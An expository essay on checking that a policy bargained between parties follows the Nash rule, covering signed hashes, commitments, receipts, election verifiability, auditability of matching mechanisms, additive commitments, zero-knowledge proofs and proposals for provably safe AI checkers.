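Comparing hashes of the whole file lets the parties detect an operator who sends out different versions. A and B can do this by telephone, with one reading the 64 characters to the other. The channel must be outside the operator's control, since whoever relays the messages could replace the hashes too. Larger groups can use a public log where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them. Software suppliers face the same problem, and *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz,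 Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for logs of signed statements. An earlier draft, the IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024), defines *non-equivocation* as a state in which the log's operator cannot show different views of the log to different readers.

Commitments make each party fix its submission before seeing the other's and prevent it from changing the submission afterwards. Without them, A could wait for B's submission, work out that claiming a fallback of 7 would bring A 7.5 and leave B with 3, and then submit 7. Cryptographers call the inability to change a committed value *binding*, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a stronger kind that also ties each value to its position in a list, so nobody could swap the reward for x with the reward for z. The random number in each submission keeps the other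 party from guessing the contents. A's submission for the cluster has only four numbers, and without the random one B could hash every plausible combination until one matched A's commitment.

A party can still read everyone else's submissions, refuse to reveal its own, and hope for a second round in which it knows their numbers. The parties can remove that incentive by agreeing beforehand that a refusal ends the negotiation and leaves everyone at the fallback. For the same reason, they must agree on a world model before the optimiser runs. If it ran while two models were still under discussion, its operator could press for the one whose solution the operator preferred.

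Another risk is that someone reuses an old certificate or submission. A's fallback may really have been 5 last year, when it had a good offer from a cloud provider that has since lapsed, and the mixture worth (6.5, 5) was then the right answer. Last year's certificate now fails because the new file has a different hash. The recorder might instead copy A's old submission, with its genuine signature, into the new file. To guard against this, each submission contains the identifier of its negotiation. The verifier in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* similarly rejects expired records and can keep a list of random numbers it has already accepted.

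The certificate should also state which claim it certifies. Weights of 2 and 1 prove that (6.5, 5) is Pareto-optimal regardless of the disagreement point, and an operator could present that proof as though it supported the Nash claim. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes certificates for AI agents' actions that contain an identifier for the formal rule, the version of the software that translated it, the action, the public inputs and the approved settings of the proof system. A bargaining certificate could similarly list the kind of claim and the version of the checking rules.

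### How receipts settle a complaint

Signatures alone do not settle every dispute. Suppose B signed a draft with its fallback mistyped as −4, then signed a corrected version with 2, and the published file contains the draft. Both signatures are genuine, but the receipt contains the hash of the version the recorder accepted, so anyone can hash both versions and see which one matches. The recorder is at fault if the corrected version matches, and B is at fault if the draft does. The receipt also protects an honest recorder, because B cannot later claim to have sent something else.

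Election researchers have studied such complaints because voters and officials can both lie. In *End-to-end verifiability* (2015), Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues describe a "defaming attack", in which voters forge receipts to accuse an honest system of losing votes. Signed receipts make forgery hard, but a malicious voting machine could print invalid signatures on only the receipts of voters whose ballots it plans to discard. Voters therefore need their own way to check the signature before they leave. B faces the same risk if it doesn't check the signature when it gets the receipt.

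*Dispute Resolution in Voting* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2020) defines a dispute as resolvable if any third party can determine unambiguously who is right. It also requires timeliness, meaning that an honest voter whose ballot is wrongly recorded must hold convincing evidence by the end of the election. The analysis, done partly with Tamarin, a tool that proves properties of communication protocols, identifies which channels and trusted participants make this possible. Some protocols can achieve it, but only under strong assumptions, such as that certain messages never get lost. The hard case is when the recorder never sends a receipt, because an outsider cannot tell whether the recorder ignored B or B submitted nothing.

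A small group, unlike an electorate, can avoid this problem by giving the file no effect until every party has signed its hash. A party could block the agreement by withholding its signature, but it could always have rejected the agreement and taken its fallback.

### The same chain of checks in elections

The protocol resembles what election researchers call end-to-end verifiability, which divides the evidence for a result into separate links.

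| Election check | Who can make it | Counterpart for a bargained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended: the electronic ballot matches the voter's choice | The voter | The party works out what familiar policies are worth to it under its own submission |
| Recorded as cast: the ballot reached the public list unchanged | The voter, or someone the voter asks | The party finds its signed submission in the published file |
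| Counted as recorded: the tally follows from the public list | Anyone | Anyone runs a checker on the file and the certificate |

*An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) calls the voter's own two checks individual verifiability, and the check that any observer can make universal verifiability. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) adds that voters and auditors must be free to choose any software they rely on for checking, which here means that the parties must be free to use their own checkers. The universal check is meaningful only if everybody first agrees on the list. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) starts its verifiable count only after there is consensus on the correct set of encrypted votes, and names voters' digital signatures as one defence against stuffed ballots, which correspond to the invented parties here.

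The vote-count checker with the machine-code proof covers only the last step, the count, as Ghale and colleagues explain. In a later talk, *A Formally Verified Single Transferable Vote Scheme with Fractional Values* (2021), Ghale, Goré and Pattinson note that their method requires the authorities to publish every ballot in plain text. This exposes voters to what they call the Sicilian attack, in which a criminal orders a voter to rank the minor candidates in an unusual sequence and then looks for that sequence in the published ballots.

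Secrecy makes the first link much harder in an election. A voter must be convinced that an encrypted ballot contains the right choice without being able to prove that choice to anyone who might buy or coerce the vote. In one solution, the voter produces several encrypted ballots and casts only one, and the system decrypts the others. The machine cannot predict which ballot the voter will cast, so it risks exposure whenever it encrypts the wrong choice. If the parties are willing to show each other their utilities, each can open its own submission on a second computer. A's engineers might find that y is worth 0.6 to A instead of 6, because someone typed 0.06 for the daily reward.

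Elections can rely on samples. If a system alters 100 of 10,000 ballots and 300 voters check theirs at random, the chance that at least one of them finds an altered ballot is about 95 per cent. Sampling doesn't work with only two parties, and a false entry can go unnoticed if just one of them fails to check. Signatures help because B can check A's signature even if A checks nothing.

### Proof-carrying output

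The closest published design for AI systems is *proof-carrying output*. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that returns each answer with a machine-checkable proof that the answer complies with a rule. A named authority publishes the rule, which is a test that takes the signed inputs and the output and that a computer can always decide. An independent program validates the proof before anyone acts on the answer. The user then commits the query, the rule, the output, the proof, the validator's version and the time to an append-only ledger, and reveals the proof only if an auditor asks.

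The ledger is meant to have four properties. *Binding* prevents the user from swapping the recorded material later, *hiding* keeps it confidential until an audit, and *temporal ordering* shows that the record came before the action. The fourth, *audit correctness*, concerns the verdict an auditor reaches on opening the record. Avni and colleagues argue that these properties together stop anyone from disowning an AI-mediated decision, which neither an AI's answer nor a formal proof can do alone. They built working examples for tax calculations, the compliance of self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations.

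A bargaining claim fits the format because the published rule could be the checker's tests, which run over finite lists of states and actions. Recording the validator's version would also help if someone found a fault in it, as has happened with the Lean and Rocq kernels, because the parties could see which earlier acceptances to recheck.

Avni and colleagues state that their design does not cover the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the specification. The two false files get through because of the first exclusion. The ledger's timestamp comes too late to prevent this. It shows that the record existed before anyone acted on the policy, but not that the inputs were fixed before the optimiser ran. The parties would also need the six steps.

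### When a party signs a false number

A can sign a fallback of 5 when the truth is 2. Every signature, hash and receipt will still verify, and the certificate for (6.5, 5) will be valid. A can also misstate its rewards. If it reports 0.45 a day for y instead of 0.6, the certified solution becomes six parts y to one part x. Under A's true rewards, that solution is worth about 6.29 to A and 5.43 to B. The protocol proves what A submitted, but it cannot prove that A was honest. The record may help B if the truth comes out later.

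Since the 1970s, economists have studied the temptation to misreport utilities as a game in which the parties choose what to report and a bargaining rule uses those reports to choose the outcome. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considered two agents who divide several goods under rules that include Nash's. He showed that false reports need not lead to an arbitrary outcome. His benchmark is a market in which both agents have equal budgets and buy the goods at market prices, and neither can buy more of a good than exists. Any division that this market could produce under their true utilities is also an equilibrium of the reporting game, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its report alone.

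In the pie example, the Nash rule gives a risk-averse agent one third, and that agent can gain by lying about its risk aversion. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) works through a version with two goods. If the agents may claim only to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, the risk-averse agent pretends to be neutral and raises its share from a third to a half, while the neutral agent cannot gain by lying. If any claim is allowed, the game has many equilibria, in which the risk-averse agent's share ranges from a quarter to a half. An agent that can credibly commit to its report first can choose among these equilibria.

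Committing first is an advantage in the cluster too. Suppose A commits to a fallback of 7 and shows B the submission and the receipt before B commits. B's best reply is to claim a fallback just under 4, which leaves B with just under 4 and A with just over 7. If both claim 7, no policy gives both at least 7, so the checker rejects every proposal and each party gets its true fallback of 2. The protocol lets parties keep their commitments hidden, but it cannot stop A from revealing its own.

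The checking inequality gives a truthful party some protection. Let *M* be B's gain under the alternative that is best for B among those that leave A at least its claimed fallback. A's fraction is not negative, so B's fraction, *M* divided by B's gain under the proposal, is at most 2, and B keeps at least half of *M*. Gómez credits Sobel with seeing the importance of this property for reporting games. The guarantee works well against false claims about risk, because these do not change *M*, but poorly against false fallbacks. When A claims a fallback of 2, *M* is 6 and B is sure of a gain of 3, but when A claims 7, *M* is 2 and B gains 1.

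### Who vouches for the fallback and the world model

Unlike a ballot, which only records a voter's choice, a disagreement utility combines a preference with a factual claim about what would happen without a deal. Outsiders can often examine the factual claim. For example, B might ask for the cloud provider's written offer, or for last year's usage records signed by someone independent.

The parties can also write the fallback into the world model as an ordinary policy and let the checker calculate each disagreement utility from the reward tables. In the cluster example, "each side uses its own old machines" would be a fourth policy with a daily reward of 0.2 for each party. To get a fallback of 5, A would have to claim that its old machines give it 0.5 a day. B may be able to test those machines and catch a false claim about their speed, but A could still lie about how much it values that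 speed.

All the parties have to vouch for the world model, since it belongs to no single one of them, but their signatures on the file show at most that they agreed to it. Suppose that switching between the two queues wastes so much computing time that y really earns each party only 0.45 a day. Then y is worth 4.5 to each, and both would do better with the coin toss between x and z, which is worth 5 to each. The certificate for y is still valid for the file, which both parties signed in good faith. A trial run of each policy would have revealed the mistake in this three-policy cluster, but such trials are not easy for a model with thousands of states. Gabbay reaches a similar conclusion about certificates for AI agents. Mathematics and cryptography alone cannot settle whether the formal rule reflects what people need, which is a matter for governance and risk management.

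### Changing the units

A false report that changes only the scale of a party's numbers does no harm, because the Nash rule's choice does not depend on that scale. If B multiplies its rewards and its fallback by ten, the factor cancels in each of B's fractions in the test, and B gains nothing. Any constant added to all of B's utilities and to its fallback also cancels. If B multiplies only its rewards by ten, the effect is the same as claiming a fallback of 0.2 instead of 2, which weakens its own position.

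A rule that maximises a plain sum of utilities behaves quite differently.

| Policy | Original sum | B's numbers × 10 | A's numbers × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 + 20 = 28 | 24 + 2 = 26 |
| y | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 60 = 66 | 18 + 6 = 24 |
| z | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 80 = 82 | 6 + 8 = 14 |

With the original numbers y wins, but B can obtain z, and A can obtain x, by changing units. Parties who prefer to use a sum first need to agree on a common scale. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, studies a rule that rescales each party's utilities to run from zero to one before adding them. In the cluster example, the sums are then 1 for x, 4/3 for y and 1 for z, whatever units the parties used.

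Changing a party's units can also invalidate a Pareto certificate, although it does not change which policies are Pareto-optimal. Weights of 1 and 1 certify y in the original file. If B resubmits its numbers multiplied by ten, y is still Pareto-optimal, but z now scores 82 against y's 66, so those weights no longer certify y. Weights of 1 and 1/10 restore the original scores, but the optimiser has to issue a new certificate that contains them and the new file's hash.

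## What a party can check when the others' utilities are private

The file that protects the parties against tampering also shows every party the others' rewards and fallbacks, which some parties will refuse to publish. A's reward table reveals what each kind of job is worth to its business, and its fallback reveals how badly it needs a deal, which B could exploit next time. Each party could instead send its submission privately to the optimiser's operator, who would publish only the policy.

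If the operator raises A's disagreement utility from 2 to 5, the optimiser again returns the mixture worth (6.5, 5), but this time B has no file to inspect. B can't tell that it should have got 6 instead of 5, because the optimiser would return the same mixture if A's fallback really were 5. A gains from the change, so it has no reason to complain.

### Innocent explanations

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) say that a participant has an *innocent explanation* for what it observes if the others could have made reports that would lead to the same observation under the announced rules. They call a deviation from the rules *safe* if every participant always has such an explanation. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who offers $100 and pays $99 can always suppose that someone else offered $99.

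Safe deviations in bargaining can hurt everybody. Suppose the optimiser returns the coin toss between x and z, worth 5 to each party, instead of y.

| Policy | True utility (A, B) | What B can suppose about A | What A can suppose about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8, 2 | 8 | 2 |
| y | 6, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| z | 2, 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Fallback | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

If A valued y at only 2, the coin toss would be the Nash solution. Both gains would be 3, and x, y and z would score 6/3 + 0/3, 2/3 + 4/3 and 0/3 + 6/3, which all equal the limit of 2. A can reason the same way about B. Each party therefore accepts the coin toss because it thinks the other dislikes y, and neither finds out that the other would prefer y too.

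B can find an explanation of this kind for almost any proposal. Let $u_B$ be B's utility under the proposal and $d_B$ its fallback. B can suppose that A's reward table is exactly the opposite of its own, so that A loses whatever B gains, and that A's fallback is $d_B - 2u_B$. Both parties then gain $u_B - d_B$ from the proposal, and an alternative worth $v_B$ to B scores

$$\frac{(-v_B - d_B + 2u_B) + (v_B - d_B)}{u_B - d_B} = 2.$$

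Every alternative scores exactly 2, so the proposal passes the Nash test. On its own, B can reject only proposals that do not beat its fallback.

### How many parties it takes to expose a deviation

A and B could expose the coin toss by sharing what they know. In *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, Grigoryan and Möller (2024) measure how many participants must share information to expose a fault under different rules. They studied school admissions, where applicants know their own rankings, priority scores and places but not other people's. An audit of elementary admissions in Chicago for 2016–17 found faults in nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 cases. Some principals did not know the rules, and others broke them to favour relatives or the children of staff. In Boston in 2020, a student's tutor, rather than the school system's audit, discovered that officials had wrongly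 kept students from applying to the city's exam schools.

Grigoryan and Möller call any outcome other than the one the announced rule prescribes a *deviation*, whether it comes from fraud or a mistake. A group detects a deviation if no reports from people outside the group could have led the rule to give the group's members what they received. Each deviation has a smallest group that can detect it. The *auditability index* is the size of the largest such group across all deviations, and the worst-case index is the largest value of the auditability index across all possible reports. Both lie between 1 and the number of participants, and a low index means that a small group is enough to detect any deviation.

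Grigoryan and Möller, in *Auditability in School Choice*, give short proofs of deviation for three admission rules, including *serial dictatorship* and *Immediate Acceptance*. Under serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a fixed, public order. If the assignment is wrong, the first applicant in the order who did not get the school she should have prefers that school to her own, and someone lower in the order holds her seat there. The rule never produces such a pair, so these two applicants can prove the deviation together. Under Immediate Acceptance, schools first fill their seats from the applicants who ranked them first, then from those who ranked them second, and so on, and every acceptance is final. Two applicants can again prove a deviation, one who should have had a seat and one who received it instead.

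*Deferred Acceptance* differs because schools accept applicants only provisionally. Rejected applicants move down their lists, and a school drops a provisional applicant when one with higher priority applies. Suppose Dina ranks North first and South second, Eli ranks South first and North second, and Femi ranks West first. Each school has one seat. North gives priority to Eli, then Femi, then Dina, while South gives priority to Dina, then Femi, then Eli. The applicants' first choices all differ, so Dina should go to North, Eli to South and Femi to West. The authority instead sends Dina to South and Eli to North.

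Dina and Eli can see that they would both like to swap back, but that does not prove a fault. If Femi had ranked North first and West second, she would have displaced Dina at North, Dina would have displaced Eli at South, Eli would have displaced Femi at North, and Femi would have ended at West. The rule would then have produced the assignment they see. They need Femi's ranking to rule this out, and with more applicants they may need everyone's. Grigoryan and Möller show that publishing the whole assignment, all the rankings and the admission cutoffs does not remove the problem.

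| Rule | Participants needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| First-price auction | 2 |
| Serial dictatorship | 2 |
| Immediate Acceptance | 2 |
| Some sequential dictatorships, where earlier choices determine who chooses next | N − 1 |
| Deferred Acceptance | N |
| Second-price auction | N, whatever the bids |

An index of 1 would be even better, but an object-assignment rule with this index can never produce some of the possible assignments. It will therefore sometimes fail to give everyone their first choice, even when all the first choices are different.

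The difference matters when an auditor sees only a sample of the records. If the sample is a random half, it includes both of the records that expose a deviation under Immediate Acceptance about a quarter of the time. Under Deferred Acceptance, an auditor who saw all the records but one would still miss the deviations that are hardest to detect. Many American school districts have nevertheless moved from Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance since the early 2000s, possibly because Deferred Acceptance is *strategy-proof*, meaning that no applicant can do better by giving a false ranking.

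The Nash rule belongs at the bottom of the table with the second-price auction. Take any deviation that leaves each of *n* parties above its fallback, and suppose that every party except *j* pools its information. With $u_i$ as the utilities under the wrong policy and $w_i = 1/(u_i - d_i)$, party *j* might have submitted the reward table

$$r_j(s,a) = -\sum_{i \ne j} w_i\, r_i(s,a)$$

and a fallback of $u_j - 1$. Party *j*'s utility then cancels the weighted sum of the others' under every policy, so every alternative scores exactly *n* and the wrong policy passes. The group can't exclude this, even though it sees the whole policy. Any smaller group knows less, so the parties have to pool the information of all *n*.

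This argument allows *j* to submit any table. The parties can make deviations easier to catch by restricting what a submission may contain. If A's reward has to be the number of its jobs finished each day, and everyone can read the cluster's log, B can calculate A's table itself and see that y is better than the coin toss for both sides. B would still not catch the mixture worth (6.5, 5), which is right if A's fallback is 5, because A's fallback is the one number B cannot see.

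Grigoryan and Möller also interpret their index as a measure of how much privacy is lost in proving a deviation. To prove one in court, an auditor has to reveal two people's reports if the index is 2, and possibly everyone's if it is N, as it is for a wrongly bargained policy.

### Transparent and credible mechanisms

In *Transparent matching mechanisms*, Möller (2026) studies when participants can detect that an authority has deviated from its announced rule, without pooling their information. Each agent receives at most one indivisible object, no money changes hands, and each agent's strict ranking of the objects is private. Everyone knows the agents, the objects, the agents' priority scores and the announced rule, which must be strategy-proof. Everyone also sees the entire final assignment. A rule is *transparent* if the authority has no safe deviation from it, meaning one that no participant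 can detect.

An efficient rule of this kind is transparent exactly when it is a sequential dictatorship, and Deferred Acceptance is transparent exactly when it reduces to a serial dictatorship. Möller has a stronger result for efficient rules that are also *group-strategy-proof*, meaning that no group can profit by submitting false rankings together. Under any such rule except a sequential dictatorship, the authority can return inefficient assignments without any single agent noticing. In his example, two agents each receive the object the other wants, and each supposes that the other is content, as A and B do with the coin toss.

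The authority has much less room to deviate from Deferred Acceptance. A deviation is safe exactly when the resulting rule is still *stable*, meaning that no agent receives something worse than nothing, and no object that an agent prefers to its own is left unassigned or given to somebody with lower priority for it. An agent can check this from its own ranking, the priorities and the published assignment. It cannot check efficiency this way, because the gain from a trade also depends on what the other side wants.

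In a bargain, the counterpart of stability is a guaranteed minimum that each party can calculate from its own table. A and B might agree that each must receive at least half of the largest gain it could get from any policy. That largest gain is 6 for each, so each can check, without information from the other, that it gains at least 3. The coin toss passes because it gives each exactly 3, but the parties cannot check privately whether another policy would have been better for both.

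Möller's theorems do not apply directly to the Nash rule, because the rule is not strategy-proof (A profits by claiming a fallback of 5) and the parties report tables of numbers instead of rankings. The argument with the opposite reward table applies instead, and its result is harsher because almost every deviation is safe, including the inefficient ones.

Unlike Möller and unlike Grigoryan and Möller, Akbarpour and Li ask why the authority would deviate. They call a mechanism *credible* if the auctioneer, who talks to each bidder privately, does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation. They consider revenue-maximising auctions in which only the winner pays and bidders draw their private values independently from the same distribution, subject to a regularity condition. Among the auctions in which everybody bids once, only the first-price auction is credible. Among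 the strategy-proof ones, only the ascending auction is credible, under some further technical conditions. The second-price auction is strategy-proof and needs only one round, but the auctioneer can profit by inventing a higher second bid. No auction in this class is credible, strategy-proof and limited to one round of bidding.

With a bargained policy, the operator's interests matter. An operator with no stake in the cluster gains nothing from altering A's fallback, although it may still make mistakes. If A runs the optimiser, it gains from every safe deviation towards x. The first-price auction limits such cheating because a winner's payment depends only on its own bid. The Nash rule lacks this protection because each party's result depends on the others' reports. In an ascending auction, an auctioneer who invents bids may drive the real bidders away. B's threat to leave is a weak deterrent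 here, because B gets 5 from the mixture and 2 from walking away.

### Why not ask someone everybody trusts?

The parties could show all the submissions to an auditor, who would run the checker and report only the verdict. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski describe how a similar plan failed for Goethe (*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, 2026). He wanted to learn what a publisher would pay for one of his poems, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that much.

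Cryptography can do some of the checking in place of such a person. Grigoryan and Möller intend their theory for situations where cryptographic protocols are unavailable or impractical.

### Commitments that can be added

The hash commitments used to fix the submissions can only be opened by revealing everything they commit to. An *additive commitment* also lets anyone combine commitments to two numbers into a commitment to their sum, without learning either number.

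In a toy version of Torben Pedersen's common commitment scheme, a party hides a number *m* with a random number *r* by publishing the remainder of $2^m \times 3^r$ on division by 23. If A commits to its fallback of 2 with the random number 3, it publishes the remainder of 4 × 27 = 108, which is 16. B's fallback is also 2, and with the random number 5 it publishes 6. Multiplying the two commitments gives 96, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the commitment to 4 with the random number 8, which is the remainder of $2^4 \times 3^8$. If someone reveals the sum 4 and the combined random number 8, anyone can confirm the sum without being shown either fallback. Raising a commitment to the power 10 multiplies the hidden number by 10.

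The toy numbers are far too small for real use. Because $2^8$ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, a cheat can turn powers of 3 into powers of 2 and open A's commitment of 16 as a fallback of 5 with the random number 4. Real schemes use groups so large that nobody knows how to find the corresponding exponent. The parties should also derive the two base numbers from a public recipe, so that nobody can choose them to have a known exponent. The existence of this exponent also protects privacy, because it means that for every possible fallback some random number gives 16. The commitment by itself therefore reveals nothing about the fallback, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

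The tests in the bargaining checker combine the parties' rewards only in weighted sums, which suits these commitments well. In the following version, the world model, the policy, the weights and the table V are public, and the operator sees the reward tables because the optimiser needs them. The parties trust the operator to keep their numbers secret but not to use them correctly.

1. **Submission.** Each party publishes a signed additive commitment to every reward and to its fallback, and sends the numbers and the random numbers privately to the operator. Everyone writes the amounts as whole numbers of some small unit.
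2. **Weights.** Policy y earns A its daily reward for what amounts to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 undiscounted days. Anyone can therefore raise A's commitment for y to the power 10 and divide by the commitment to its fallback. The result hides 10 × 0.6 − 2 = 4, which is A's gain. The operator opens it, and everybody sees that A's weight must be 1/4. B's weight follows in the same way.
3. **Totals.** For each state and action, anyone can combine the parties' commitments into one that hides the weighted total reward. The operator opens the totals, which are 0.25 for x, 0.3 for y and 0.25 for z.
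4. **Ordinary arithmetic.** The checker tests the inequalities with these totals. At the start, V must not exceed the proposal's own weighted score, which is 10 × 0.3 = 3.

The operator can no longer pretend that A's fallback is 5. To get the mixture of y and x accepted, it would have to open A's gain as 1.5, but the commitments A signed combine to 4.5.

### What the totals reveal

With two parties, this method protects almost nothing. B multiplies the totals by 4 to get 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, then subtracts its own rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. That leaves 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which is A's whole table. Since A's gain of 4 is also public, B can work out A's fallback too. A could multiply all its numbers by a secret factor before committing to them, because the Nash rule's result doesn't depend on units. B would then learn A's rewards and fallback only relative to each other, but the rule uses only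 those relative values, and they would be enough for B to exploit A next time.

Adding a third party can stop B from deducing A's rewards. Suppose that party C also uses the cluster, has a fallback of 2 and earns daily rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 from x, y and z. The Nash solution is still y, all three gains are 4, and the opened totals are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.35. B can deduce that A and C together earn 1.2 from x, 1.2 from y and 0.6 from z, but not how much each earns. If C tells B its rewards, B can deduce A's too.

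Repeated negotiation can also reveal private utilities. If the same parties negotiate again with unchanged tables and the policy leads to different relative weights for A and C, B gets a second equation for every entry and can solve for the two unknowns, A's and C's utilities.

In larger models with many states, the exact gains are fractions with very long denominators, so the operator has to round them and show that each rounding error is small and in the safe direction. Additive commitments alone can confirm that two hidden numbers are equal, but not that one is larger than the other.

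### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The simplest kind shows that a prover knows a secret exponent *r* for which $h^r = C$, where *h* and *C* are public. A prover can use this kind to show that two additive commitments hide the same number, because dividing one commitment by the other cancels the number and leaves only a power of *h*.

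The prover picks a random number *t* and sends $T = h^t$. The checker replies with a random challenge *c*. The prover answers with $z = t + cr$, and the checker confirms that $h^z = T \times C^c$. A prover who could answer two different challenges for the same *T* could calculate *r* from the two answers. A prover who doesn't know *r* can therefore answer at most one challenge, and must guess it before sending *T*.

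The checker learns nothing about *r*, because it could have produced a convincing record of the exchange by itself, choosing *c* and *z* first and then setting $T = h^z / C^c$. In practice the prover usually calculates the challenge *c* as a hash of its own message and the statement, so that it can publish one proof that anyone can check later.

This type of proof can cover the whole bargaining check. The optimiser proves that it knows reward tables, fallbacks and a table V that match the published commitments and pass every test for the published policy. As with an open certificate, it need not prove anything about its search.

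The optimiser must express the tests as additions, multiplications and comparisons. With additive commitments, additions and multiplications by public numbers, such as the transition probabilities, take little computation. The example with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 3 parties has 30,000 products of hidden weights and hidden rewards, but its 10,000 inequalities take more work. To show that a hidden difference is not negative, the optimiser commits to its binary digits, proves that each digit is 0 or 1, and proves that the digits represent the difference. With 64 digits per difference, this requires 640,000 small proofs that a digit is 0 or 1. Modern proof systems combine such steps into far fewer checks.

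No proof system can hide what the published policy itself implies about A's utilities. When B sees y, it knows that A's utilities and its own must together pass the Nash test. B can deduce that A gains at most twice as much from x as from y, and at most half as much from z as from y. A actually gains one and a half times as much from x as from y, and nothing from z.

### Mechanisms that stay hidden

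Canetti and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to hide the rules instead of the reports. In their example, a buyer who knows what a seller believes about demand could infer the seller's costs, which may be a trade secret, from the price the seller commits to. In their protocol, the seller first commits to a hidden rule and proves that it has certain properties, for example that buyers lose nothing by taking part or by telling the truth. The buyer then reports its value, and the seller announces the outcome with a proof that the hidden rule produced it. The seller never has to disclose the rule.

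Canetti and colleagues ask four things of such a protocol. First, it must be *hiding*, which they test by running it with two different rules in random order. If the reports and outcomes are the same in both runs, someone who sees the messages must not be able to tell which run used which rule with a probability noticeably above one half. Second, it must be *committing*, so that a seller who departs from the rule fails the check with a probability close to 1. Third, it must work for every rule that has the promised properties. Fourth, honest participants should need hardly more computing power than they would with a published rule. Canetti and colleagues prove that one protocol can satisfy all four, for any number of players and any property of the rule that the designer wants to prove.

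The guarantee holds only if certain well-studied problems are hard to compute and a cheater has neither vastly more computing power than exists today nor extraordinary luck. Website security relies on the same kind of assumptions.

In the bargaining problem the rule is public and the reports are secret, but the idea of committing to a hidden rule and proving facts about it can be adapted. From B's point of view, the Nash rule combined with A's private report is a hidden rule that maps B's report to a policy. The operator could commit to this hidden rule and prove that it is the Nash rule applied to the numbers A signed. The operator could not prove that B does best by reporting truthfully, because that is false under the Nash rule.

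Secrecy also makes false reports harder to challenge. In an open file, B can see that A claims a fallback of 5 and ask for the cloud provider's written offer. If the fallback is hidden, B does not know there is anything to question. One remedy is for the provider to sign the offer and for the proof to show that A's hidden fallback equals the signed amount. B would then rely on the signature without seeing the amount.

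### Paying for privacy

| What the parties publish | What B can check | What B learns about A |
|---|---|---|
| The policy only | That it beats B's fallback | Only what follows from the outcome |
| The whole input file and the certificate | The full Nash claim, line by line | Everything |
| Additive commitments, two parties | The full Nash claim | Everything except the units, at best |
| Additive commitments, three or more parties | The full Nash claim | Sums, unless the others collude or negotiate repeatedly |
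| Commitments and a zero-knowledge proof | The full Nash claim, as a single verdict | Only what follows from the outcome |

The private checks enlarge the trusted base. With a zero-knowledge proof, B relies on the hardness assumptions, the choice of base numbers, the random number generators, the program that verifies the proof and the translation of the checker into small arithmetic steps. A gap in that translation can be hard to see. Suppose it leaves out the proof that each binary digit is 0 or 1. If the optimiser claims that the coin toss between x and z is the Nash solution, the inequality for y fails by 1/15, so the hidden difference, counted in fifteenths, is −1. The optimiser can enter −1 as the last "digit" and 0 for all the others, and the verifying program accepts the proof.

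B also can no longer settle a dispute by pointing to a line that anyone can recompute, because a zero-knowledge proof is accepted or rejected as a whole. If two verification programs disagree about the proof, the parties need someone who understands the proof system, and far fewer people do than can check basic arithmetic.

If B suspects a fault, the parties can open their submissions to a judge, who compares them with the commitments and runs the ordinary checker. Detecting a deviation from the Nash rule requires every party's information, so all parties would have to agree in advance to open their submissions on request. Otherwise, one party could block the inquiry by refusing.

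The owners of the cluster would lose little by showing each other four numbers each, and either of them could still check the claim by hand. Two competitors whose tables contain trade secrets gain almost nothing from additive commitments, so they have to choose between disclosure and a full zero-knowledge proof. The proof can be worthwhile for them, provided that they test the translation with known false claims, such as the coin toss, before they rely on it.

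## How much expertise an audit demands

Several advocates of guaranteed safe AI expect an auditor to need very little skill. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels. Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee, and levels 1 to 3 are increasingly broad tests. At levels 4 and 5, an automated tool keeps generating inputs that might make the system fail. The methods at levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every possible input if run forever, and at level 8 the tester also knows how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure, and it includes formal proofs. At level 10, people can also read and check the proof themselves.

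A footnote makes an exception for formal proofs, for which level 9 is enough. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one and can be done with a few hundred lines of code, so "humans need not understand the system or proof", only that code. The cluster's certificate is at level 10 because anyone can follow its three numbers. The certificate with 4,000 numbers for 1,000 states is at level 9, but according to the footnote a party is no worse off than at level 10.

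Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the same argument in *Provably safe systems* before co-writing Dalrymple's paper. They write that "mathematical proofs are cheap to check with inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware", and that it doesn't matter whether the AI that produced a proof is trustworthy. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) gave the checker's size as 300 lines of Python.

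Pattinson says the skills needed to write a vote checker "do not extend beyond the skills acquired in a first programming course". His counting rules look much like the text of the electoral law. He contrasts his approach with an earlier proposal to write voting rules in linear logic, a specialised formal system. People could then have used existing proof checkers, but only someone who knew linear logic well could have told whether the rules matched the law.

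All of these claims are about the checking program. B also relies on the soundness argument, its own reward table, the disagreement point and the world model.

### Six tasks

| Task | Skill | What it involves for the cluster | Could an outsider do it for B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a checker | Ordinary computer use | Confirm sums such as 0.3 + 0.9 × 3 = 3 | Yes |
| Write a checker | A first programming course and care with fractions | Turn fewer than 20 lines of pseudocode into a program | Yes |
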